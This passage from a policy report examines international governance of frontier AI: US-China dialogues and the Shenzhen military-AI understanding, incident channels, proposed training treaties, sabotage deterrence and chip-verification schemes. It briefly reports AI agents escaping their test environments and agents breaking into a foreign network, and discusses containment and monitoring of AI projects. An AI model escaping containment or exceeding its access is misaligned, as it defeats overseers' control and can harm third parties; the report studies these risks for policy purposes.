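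The joint project is an awkward means of restraint because its members would have to keep up with the United States and China before they could ask them to slow down. Abecassis and colleagues think that strong models would be "valuable cards" in negotiations over AI, but a model two years out of date would give the members little leverage. A smaller project focused on reliability and safety would give them less power but might produce methods that every developer could use.

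### What leverage do middle powers have?

Middle powers could instead put pressure on the leaders through what they buy and sell. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a coalition that would pool its purchasing power by adopting common standards for buying AI. Members could, for example, buy only models that their own institutes had tested. But each would be tempted to leave if an American company offered it a better model sooner. Washington might also see the coalition as a challenge to its security and make separate deals with members to break it up.

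The EU has a large market, and its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models on that market to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. American companies could respond by releasing models later in Europe, and President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. The law also gives the EU much less control over models that a company uses only internally.

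The countries that supply the chip industry have more direct power. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could in theory refuse to deliver new chipmaking machines, memory or processors to any country whose largest AI projects did not admit outside inspectors. The effect on American companies would grow over several years as their existing chips aged. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, and their fear of losing that protection limits their leverage. Taiwan could hardly risk a quarrel with Washington over AI while it faces a possible Chinese invasion.

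They would also have to stay united. If each of the four independently had an 80% chance of resisting a separate American offer, the chance of all four resisting would be only 41%. The Netherlands is the only one of them that has signed even the voluntary Paris Call.

More modest demands would have a better chance. In return for enforcing American chip controls, suppliers could ask for guaranteed access to American models, notice before any future cut-off and a place for their experts in safety tests. Washington needs their help with those controls, so it could not easily dismiss the request. It would probably agree to access and testing long before it agreed to limit how fast its own companies develop AI.

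The suppliers have less to threaten China with because they already withhold their best chipmaking machines. They could offer to sell China some of those machines again if it accepted limits on its AI projects, but Washington would have to agree.

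## What have the United States and its allies been able to agree with China and Russia?

The United States already talks directly to China about AI, usually without its allies. Since 2023 the two governments have agreed on a one-sentence statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and an unwritten understanding about military AI. Russia is not a party to any of these.

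### From California to Peru

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and authorised talks on the dangers of AI. The United States sent a large delegation to the talks in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, thinks Chinese officials see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

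Sullivan also offers a less suspicious explanation, that China was more interested in using AI in factories and services than in building artificial general intelligence, so losing control of it seemed a remote danger. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts this. He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, and that its engineers follow American work closely. A government with little interest in artificial general intelligence could easily promise not to build it, but the same promise would be a real sacrifice for a government that is only short of chips.

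In November 2024 Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. A country could honour it and still use AI to interpret radar signals or recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. A president with ten minutes to decide might have little to go on except the AI's assessment. Britain, France and the United States had promised more in 2022, when they said that people would also control the steps that inform such a decision and carry it out.

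Both sides gave up very little in the Lima understanding, since no leader wants to let a machine start a nuclear war. Sullivan still valued it as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI, and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. The new administration showed little interest for more than a year.

### How Mythos revived the talks

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Before President Trump visited Beijing in May, the two governments quietly explored setting up an emergency channel for AI. At the summit they agreed to talk about safety protocols, To Vima reported. But neither side mentioned technology in its official summary of the meeting, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

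On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, for trade consultations in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry counts a session during the consultations as the two countries' first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

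Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for incidents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's name for AI, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI". Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but the ministry did not adopt the term.

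Trump and Xi seemed to want different things from the dialogue. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. At the White House, Xi spoke of a duty to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

Bessent gave a fuller agenda on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep human judgement in command. He had earlier mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the danger of terrorists or criminals obtaining cyber and biological weapons.

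Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met that month, but it is unclear whether their officials also held a separate round, or what it produced if they did.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, China, which was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific countries. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a limit for military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the limit: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose its own target would break the first version, but not the second if an officer had ordered the attack.

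VOA reported that the limit did not appear in any written statement from the meeting. The Chinese wording on AI was more general. According to an account by the state news agency Xinhua, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. He had said much the same in Washington in September, so those remarks alone would not show that the leaders had agreed on anything new about weapons. The Lima understanding was firmer in this respect, because both governments published it.

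Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would also "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). By 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

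### What the two sides would have to define

Nobody can keep or break the Shenzhen understanding in its present form, because almost every word in it could mean two things.

| Words to define | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Major" | Starting a war or a large campaign | Any attack that could kill people or cross a border |
| "Military operation" | Attacks with missiles, drones and aircraft | Also jamming, cyberattacks and moving forces onto alert |
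| "Involved" | An officer approves the operation once | A person approves each target and has time to check it |
| "Super intelligence" | Future systems more capable than people | Any AI, including the small program in a cheap drone |
| Who is bound | The two countries' armed forces | Also intelligence agencies, contractors and allied forces under joint command |

The two armies would hardly have to change anything under the loose readings, but the strict ones would require the United States to go beyond its own Directive 3000.09, which does not require a person to approve every target. Both countries would also want an exception for systems that shoot down incoming missiles, since these may have only seconds to act.

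Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI because it could let them decide faster than an enemy. Liao expects commanders under pressure to rely on machine recommendations unless their governments have clearly defined which decisions must stay with people. He also complains that experts have few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. American and Chinese officers could write some together without revealing anything about their weapons. For example, the officers might ask what each side would do if an automated patrol boat fired on the other's coastguard. Their answers would help the two governments define which decisions must stay with people.

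### The incident channel

The incident channel has a clearer purpose. If AI agents accidentally broke into a foreign network, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July, the government responsible could use the channel to say it was an accident before the other side retaliated.

The channel is worth much more if its messages come with evidence. Suppose Chinese officials find American AI agents in a power company's network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. They believe Washington would report 95% of accidents but would also pretend that 60% of attacks were accidents. A message from Washington calling the incident an accident would then raise their estimate of the chance that it was one from 50% to 61%. If Washington also had to send computer records that it could fake in only 10% of attacks, their estimate would rise to 90%.

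In the first case, if no message came, Chinese officials would put the chance of an accident at only 11%. An accident that the American government did not know about would therefore look more like an attack than it would have without the channel. Governments will usually depend on companies to tell them about such accidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore said the proposal left out the private sector.

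According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The governments also had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The United States and the Soviet Union were more precise in a 1971 agreement, in which they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

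Direct lines between Washington and Beijing have worked poorly in past crises. When American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the American defence secretary. Chinese leaders have tended to avoid calls in a crisis until they have agreed on a position, and an AI incident might leave them less time to agree on one.

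### What China wants

China called for limits on military AI well before Shenzhen. In a position paper sent to CCW members in December 2021, it urged major powers to develop such systems prudently, keep weapons under human control and not seek "absolute military advantage". The last point was clearly aimed at the United States. But China is also buying prototypes of autonomous weapons, and its definition of an unacceptable one covers almost no weapon in use. Other governments can best use China's statements by quoting them back to it.

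China has binding domestic rules on civilian AI. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. Much of the regulation concerns political content, and the 2023 rules do not cover models that companies only use internally. China also publishes broader guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its third version, released on 14 September 2026, supports sharing information about risks across borders and cooperating on test methods, according to The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*. Chinese officials have also discussed with companies whether to restrict foreigners' access to the most advanced Chinese models.

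China wants the United Nations to lead on global rules. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked on 28 September whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI. He said that the UN should be the "main channel" and that talks with the United States were also important, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, China objected to exclusive groups and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology, a description that covers American export controls.

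These positions suit China's interests. Most UN members are developing countries that want access to AI more than limits on it, and many have close economic ties with China. They would probably support Beijing against technology controls. China is much less forthcoming about inspection, without which other countries could not tell whether China was following any rules.

### What Russia wants

In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Russia has since fallen far behind in frontier models, and its government has put more effort into avoiding commitments than into proposing limits. It blocked binding rules on autonomous weapons, although it wants a treaty on cyberspace. In July 2025 it joined the other members of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and China, in calling for the UN to take the central role in governing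 AI.

Russia did not join the nuclear pledges of 2022 and 2024. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, and Russia is thought to have kept it. By most accounts a few officers in a bunker would still have to act, so a pledge of human control might not require Russia to dismantle it. The allies could reasonably ask Russia to make the same promise China made.

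The United States, China and Russia missed an opportunity to agree on military AI on 19 November, when Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first meeting of all three leaders. Their joint "peace declaration" covered nuclear risks, fuel supplies, UN reform and the powers of international courts, according to the Financial Express article *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum*. Putin said afterwards that the declaration would not force anyone to comply, The Korea Times reported. The understanding on military AI came from Trump's separate meeting with Xi.

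An agreement on frontier models could probably leave Russia out for now, but limits on drones would have to include it, because the allies on its border would otherwise face the drones it kept building.

### Obstacles on both sides

Export controls have come up at nearly every stage of the talks. The US Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips abroad only three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and two Chinese ministries objected. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent heads the Treasury and is also Washington's main negotiator on AI. He could bargain with the chip rules, but Chinese officials have some reason to wonder whether he wants to make AI safer or to contain China.

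The dialogue also began within the trade consultations, so disputes over other issues could disrupt it. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. China suspended several military talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It suspended talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 because of American weapons sales to the island. An incident channel is most valuable when relations are bad, so the two sides would do well to promise to keep it open whatever happens with trade or Taiwan.

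American policy has been erratic too. Trump opposed new guardrails in September and announced joint ones in November. That same week he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. He had just replaced the White House cyber director because of failures in American computer systems, and voters of both parties had shown they disliked the spread of data centres. These pressures may have moved him towards guardrails, but they could fade. A treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can avoid that vote by reaching an informal understanding instead, but his successor is then free to drop it, as Trump's team did with Biden's dialogue.

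Others in Washington think the talks are much too modest. After Shenzhen, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Such a law would give American negotiators more to offer, but it would alarm people who think the country's lead over China is its main protection.

### Would China gain by cheating?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours limits on AI for two reasons. First, American courts would hold American companies to an agreement, while the Communist Party could let Chinese companies ignore it. Second, China is behind, so it gains from anything that slows everyone down while it tries to speed up. Dodge and Hochberg also consider verification almost impossible, largely because a model's civilian and military uses look alike,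 as Vaynman and Volpe also argue.

Skeptics of agreements with China offer some evidence of bad faith. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign that targeted about 30 organizations and succeeded against roughly four. Less than four months earlier, Premier Li Qiang had presented China's plan for governing AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that many in Washington now think China came out ahead in earlier deals, including its entry into the World Trade Organization and the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking.

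Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and talent for as long as possible. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years; at five years, a quarter of the advantage would remain after a decade. Even by these estimates, denial would postpone, not remove, the need to decide how to live with a China that has comparable AI.

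The argument is strongest against a cap on computing power or a general slowdown. China could gain a great deal by cheating on either, and the Soviet germ warfare programme showed how long a state can hide weapons work inside civilian industry. The argument is weaker against the Shenzhen understanding, which no American court could enforce and which therefore binds the United States no more than China. Being behind also does not always make a country want limits. China refuses nuclear limits precisely because it is behind, with just over 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A country that is behind will welcome a rule that holds back the leader and resist one that preserves the gap, so China's attitude to AI limits will probably depend on the terms.

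Espionage by Chinese hackers is weak evidence of whether China would report an accident, because China would report one to protect itself. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that a channel for reporting incidents requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust.

Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, makes a similar case in The Indian Express. Reddy does not expect either country to limit the capabilities of its models, and suggests three narrower subjects for agreement. An incident channel would be the easiest. Common test methods could help both sides define a dangerous hacking ability or a secure test environment in the same way, which matters because agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all escaped their test environments in recent months. Both countries could also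 make companies check the identity of anyone who uses a model above a certain level of hacking ability. That would be difficult for China, because a company cannot check who uses a model that anyone can download.

Even these subjects carry some risk. Developers can use a good test of hacking ability to make their models better at hacking, so American and Chinese experts would have to decide which tests to share. They could start with methods for containing AI agents, which are of little use to an attacker.

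The limits that would do the most to slow an arms race tend to be the ones each side is most tempted to break. Xi does not want a machine to start a war, because the Communist Party insists on controlling the army, so a promise that people will make that decision should hold without inspectors. A promise that people will approve every target would restrain the competition in autonomous weapons much more. But each side would have a reason to break it, since an army that let its drones choose their own targets could act faster, and its rival would struggle to prove it. So far, both sides have agreed only to limits they would keep anyway. These agreements can still prevent a war that starts by mistake, but they don't give either army much reason to build less.

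### Where the allies stand

Trump met allies in Manila on his way to China. It isn't known whether he told them what he would discuss with Xi about AI, and they may have learned of the military understanding when Bessent described it on television. The three-way summit with Putin made them more uneasy. "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer," Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London told The Korea Times.

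Allies have a direct interest in the details. If fighting broke out over Taiwan, American forces would probably operate from Japan, alongside Japanese ships and missile defences. Negotiators would have to decide whether a rule about human involvement covered those Japanese systems. Japan is also one of the countries most likely to suffer if a Chinese or American system made a mistake at sea, but the incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing.

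In October 1986 President Ronald Reagan discussed abolishing ballistic missiles with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik, without consulting the European allies those missiles protected. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, flew to Camp David the next month to object. But allies improved the INF Treaty. An earlier version would have let the Soviet Union keep 100 medium-range warheads in Asia. Japan protested, and the final treaty banned the missiles everywhere. The five European countries that had American missiles on their territory, or had agreed to take them, signed their own agreement on inspections.

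The allies now have a few similar chances to ask Washington for a written version of the Shenzhen understanding and a promise to pass on any alert that affects them. In December 2026 the United States and the EU held their first dialogue on China in more than two years, in Brussels, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The State Department's summary mentioned economic security and foreign policy. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and most of the large allies will be there.

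Some allies also deal with Beijing directly. In 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, issued a joint statement in Beijing that supported international rules for military AI and a role for the UN. They also agreed to keep talking about export controls, El Balad reported, citing the South China Morning Post. Berendsen said such controls were for the Netherlands to decide, and opposed a bill in the US Congress to tighten restrictions on chipmaking machines.

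The Netherlands is well placed to mediate between the United States and China. It started the REAIM summits on military AI, China signed the statement at the first of them, and both the United States and China need ASML's cooperation. China might consider a Dutch proposal for defining human involvement, but not an American one. However, China would also like the Netherlands to loosen its export controls, and the United States may suspect China of using the military AI talks to achieve this. The Dutch could reduce that suspicion by agreeing their proposals with other allies first and keeping export controls out of the talks.

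### The Secretary-General's deadline

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Such a framework would give a say to countries outside the talks between the United States and China.

China can welcome most of the proposal because it wants the UN to lead. Its response to independent oversight will show how much it is prepared to accept, since outside experts would need to see what Chinese developers are doing. The United States has rejected "globalist" control of AI, and without US participation the framework would not cover most of the strongest models. American allies would then have to choose between joining a framework that Washington opposes and leaving China with more influence over its terms. They divided over much the same choice on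 the autonomous weapons treaty.

A year is also very short, given that the experts in Geneva needed three years to produce a non-binding text on autonomous weapons alone. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, deals only with civilian uses, so governments would first have to decide whether the new framework should cover weapons. Guterres leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to persuade them.

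## Could a joint slowdown of frontier AI be checked, and how long would it hold?

The United States and China have so far accepted only limits on AI that each would keep anyway. A joint slowdown would be harder to maintain, because a country that secretly broke it could gain a great deal. Researchers have proposed remedies ranging from a treaty with inspectors to the threat of sabotage.

### A treaty that limits training

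The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would stop making general AI models more capable, possibly for decades, but existing models could stay in use.

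The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Unrestricted |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the operations DeepSeek used to train R1, which it released in January 2025. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach the limit.

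That margin would shrink as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in under two months. A single invention can also cut the number suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold.

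For this reason, the treaty would also ban research that makes general models more capable or undermines verification. Governments would check this through interviews, whistleblowers and spying. Scher and colleagues think it is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It still looks like the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because researchers can come up with useful ideas without using a data centre.

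The United States and China would be the first members of the council that would run the agreement. They would start with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the limits as political support grew. Members would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that stayed out, and could impose sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could disrupt its project.

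Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead, might expose secrets, and could give authoritarian governments new powers to abuse. They also say the political will for it does not exist. They wanted to stop AI development before AI could do much of the work of AI research, because after that, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Amodei says AI systems have already begun to speed up the development of their successors, so a treaty signed now might need to be more intrusive than the 2025 draft.

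### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released a gentler plan on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's *AI 2040* describes this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They develop AI at a controlled pace, pause in 2035 when it matches the best human experts, and allow superintelligence in 2040. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

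In the story, both governments control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side can audit. They set a common ceiling on capability and raise it together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the project, argues that the pause should not last for many decades because agreements tend to collapse, hidden projects have time to make progress, and chips and algorithms improve until somebody could train a dangerous model on a university's equipment.

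Kokotajlo's plan would require companies to publish how they train their models, but their customers' conversations would stay private. Chinese companies could then catch up, which Kokotajlo wants. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he argues that a large gap is itself dangerous because it could give a few companies or one president enormous power. People who see the American lead as their main protection would find this part of the plan very hard to accept.

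Plan A also has to deal with the chips that both countries would go on building. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that is a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might have so many more chips by 2033 that it could get there in a month if the deal broke down. The plan would therefore let each country destroy the other's new data centres. New chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. The two countries could also build data centres in third countries, where seizing one would be less likely to start a war. Kokotajlo suggests Mongolia for the American data centres and Canada for the Chinese ones.

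Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why this safeguard matters so much. Suppose that without a deal, a chip shortage would have kept AI progress fairly slow, with a 10% risk of extinction. A stockpile of new chips could then make the breakdown of a deal far more dangerous than never having one. The stockpile would do little extra harm if disaster was almost certain anyway. The safeguard also creates a danger, because by the 2030s both economies would depend on these chips, and either government could threaten to switch them off during a quarrel over Taiwan.

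Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A explains in detail how the two governments would watch each other's chips and threaten to destroy them, but not how they would make decisions together. That is a serious gap, since they would have to agree repeatedly on when to raise the ceiling.

The project's members put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Even if it did, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. For example, it could require US companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training, down from perhaps half now. Kokotajlo guesses that this would slow progress by roughly 25 to 50%.

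### The threat of sabotage

A government might also hold back because it expects a rival to sabotage its project. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would face sabotage, which could range from covert interference and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. To make the threat less likely to cause a war, they propose building data centres far from cities, agreeing on the steps of escalation and letting each side see more of what the other is doing.

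Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but nobody has defined how much AI progress would justify sabotage. Governments would also struggle to see how far a rival had got, or to prove who had sabotaged them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that sabotage might not stop a project for long, because a developer could, for instance, keep copies of its model in several places.

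*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) treats poor visibility as the central difficulty. Suppose one in 20 large projects is a real bid for superintelligence, and spies flag 90% of the real bids and 10% of the other projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real bids. A government that attacked every flagged project would mostly hit harmless ones, and one that waited for certainty might wait too long.

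Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that governments will consider sabotage in any case, so it is better to manage the threat. This prediction is plausible, but it does not show that threats of sabotage would be stable. Fear of attack also gives a government reason to hide or bury its data centres, which would make an agreement harder to verify. An American data centre in an allied country would be a target too, so the ally could be drawn into a conflict over a project it did not control.

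### How to check what a rival is training

Both of the negotiated plans rely on checking chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, because frontier developers need it and outsiders can detect, count and control the hardware. The table sets out the four main steps. The methods come partly from If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, a draft treaty text related to the MIRI proposal.

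| Step | What governments could do now | What still needs research | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips | Make owners register them | Very little | Total computing power, and where to aim an attack |
| Count chips | Compare sales records with visits to data centres | Chips that reliably report their own location | Stockpiles and possibly military sites |
| Inspect data centres | Post guards, install cameras, and measure power, heat and network traffic | Seals that reveal tampering without guards | Layout, security and spare capacity |
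| Check what the chips are doing | Look for rough signs of training in power use and traffic | Recording and rerunning work in a way both sides trust | Model designs and customers' data, unless the system hides them |

Inspectors could count most AI chips by finding the giant data centres that hold them, which are hard to hide because they can use as much electricity as a power plant produces. They could trace most of the rest through chip companies' sales records. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips in these two ways. A later Astral Codex Ten article, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, compares chip regulation with the rules for addictive medicines, whose makers and buyers already have to register and accept inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*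 (2025) notes that governments could begin physical inspections immediately, while chips that report their location need more work.

Smuggling makes the count harder, because if Chinese companies have smuggled in American chips, their own government may not know where all of them are. Beijing could then be unable to prove that it was keeping an agreement, even if it wanted to. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing the export controls properly or repealing them.

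A rival could still hide the remaining 1.5%. How much that matters depends mostly on whether the hidden stock can grow. Suppose quadrupling the chips only doubles the speed of research. Suppose too that a country using all its chips, with the stock doubling every six months, would need 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses every human expert. A secret project with 1.5% of the original chips and no new ones would need more than 21 years. If its hidden stock also doubled every six months, it would need about four years. Inspecting chip factories may therefore be more valuable than a long search for the last few old chips.

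Kokotajlo argues that if a small secret project could reach superintelligence within two years, as some people fear, the large open projects could get there within months, so the danger of having no agreement would be even greater.

### Checking the work itself

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need to know whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an existing one. Thousands of chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, while answers to customers are mostly short. Inspectors could therefore limit training by restricting the connections between groups of chips. At 10 megabytes a second, one full update to a model with a trillion one-byte parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would take about 28 hours to send. But developers are learning to train models with less communication, so a restriction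 that works one year may fail a few years later.

A more thorough method would record the work and test samples of it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how this could work between enemies:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data moving through the data centre and turn each record into a hash, a short code that does not reveal the data but no longer matches if anyone changes it.
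2. The rival's inspectors receive the hashes, and the owner keeps the records.
3. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random. The owner has to put the matching records into a sealed computer with no outside connection.
4. That computer repeats the work and reports only what the two sides agreed to disclose, such as whether it broke a rule.

Inspectors would need to check only a small share of computing jobs. If they check one in 200, they have a 0.5% chance of finding a given forbidden job. But training a large model takes many jobs, and if a cheat runs 1,000 of them, inspectors have a 99% chance of finding at least one.

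The system would also work with chips that companies already own, and neither side would have to trust a chip made by the other. Kokotajlo expects verification equipment to add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% as much as the site. Taps on the much faster connections inside would be harder to introduce, and inspectors would probably have to start with samples.

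Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works against a hostile government. Astral Codex Ten says the technology could be ready in one or two years, but Cankaya's design is a working draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find mistakes in it. People would still have to guard the equipment, because no seal can reliably stop a skilled state from tampering with it.

False alarms may be as hard to deal with as the engineering. A record that doesn't match its hash could mean cheating or a faulty chip. If inspectors excuse too many mismatches, a cheat can blame malfunctions, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya suggests testing the system for common errors first and agreeing in advance how to investigate the rest. American officials' misreading of Iraq before the 2003 invasion shows the danger of false alarms.

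The same methods would do little to limit autonomous weapons, because a small drone carries its own computer and does not need a data centre to choose a target. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify some international AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons.

### How long would both sides keep a pause?

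Inspectors have to detect cheating early enough for the other country to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The leader starts six months ahead.

The other country, the follower, advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, as it learns from the leader. At first, diffusion provides 81% of its progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn as it gets closer. It therefore needs 12 months, not six, to catch up. In a simplified version of the model, the relationship is:

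catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the lead.

During the pause, each country can comply or secretly advance. The table gives the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

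These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Gan builds them by giving each country 1 for survival and 4 for control of the technology, or 2 if they share control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. For example:

pausing together = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5

advancing alone = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2

Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and says no evidence shows how much governments value survival or control.

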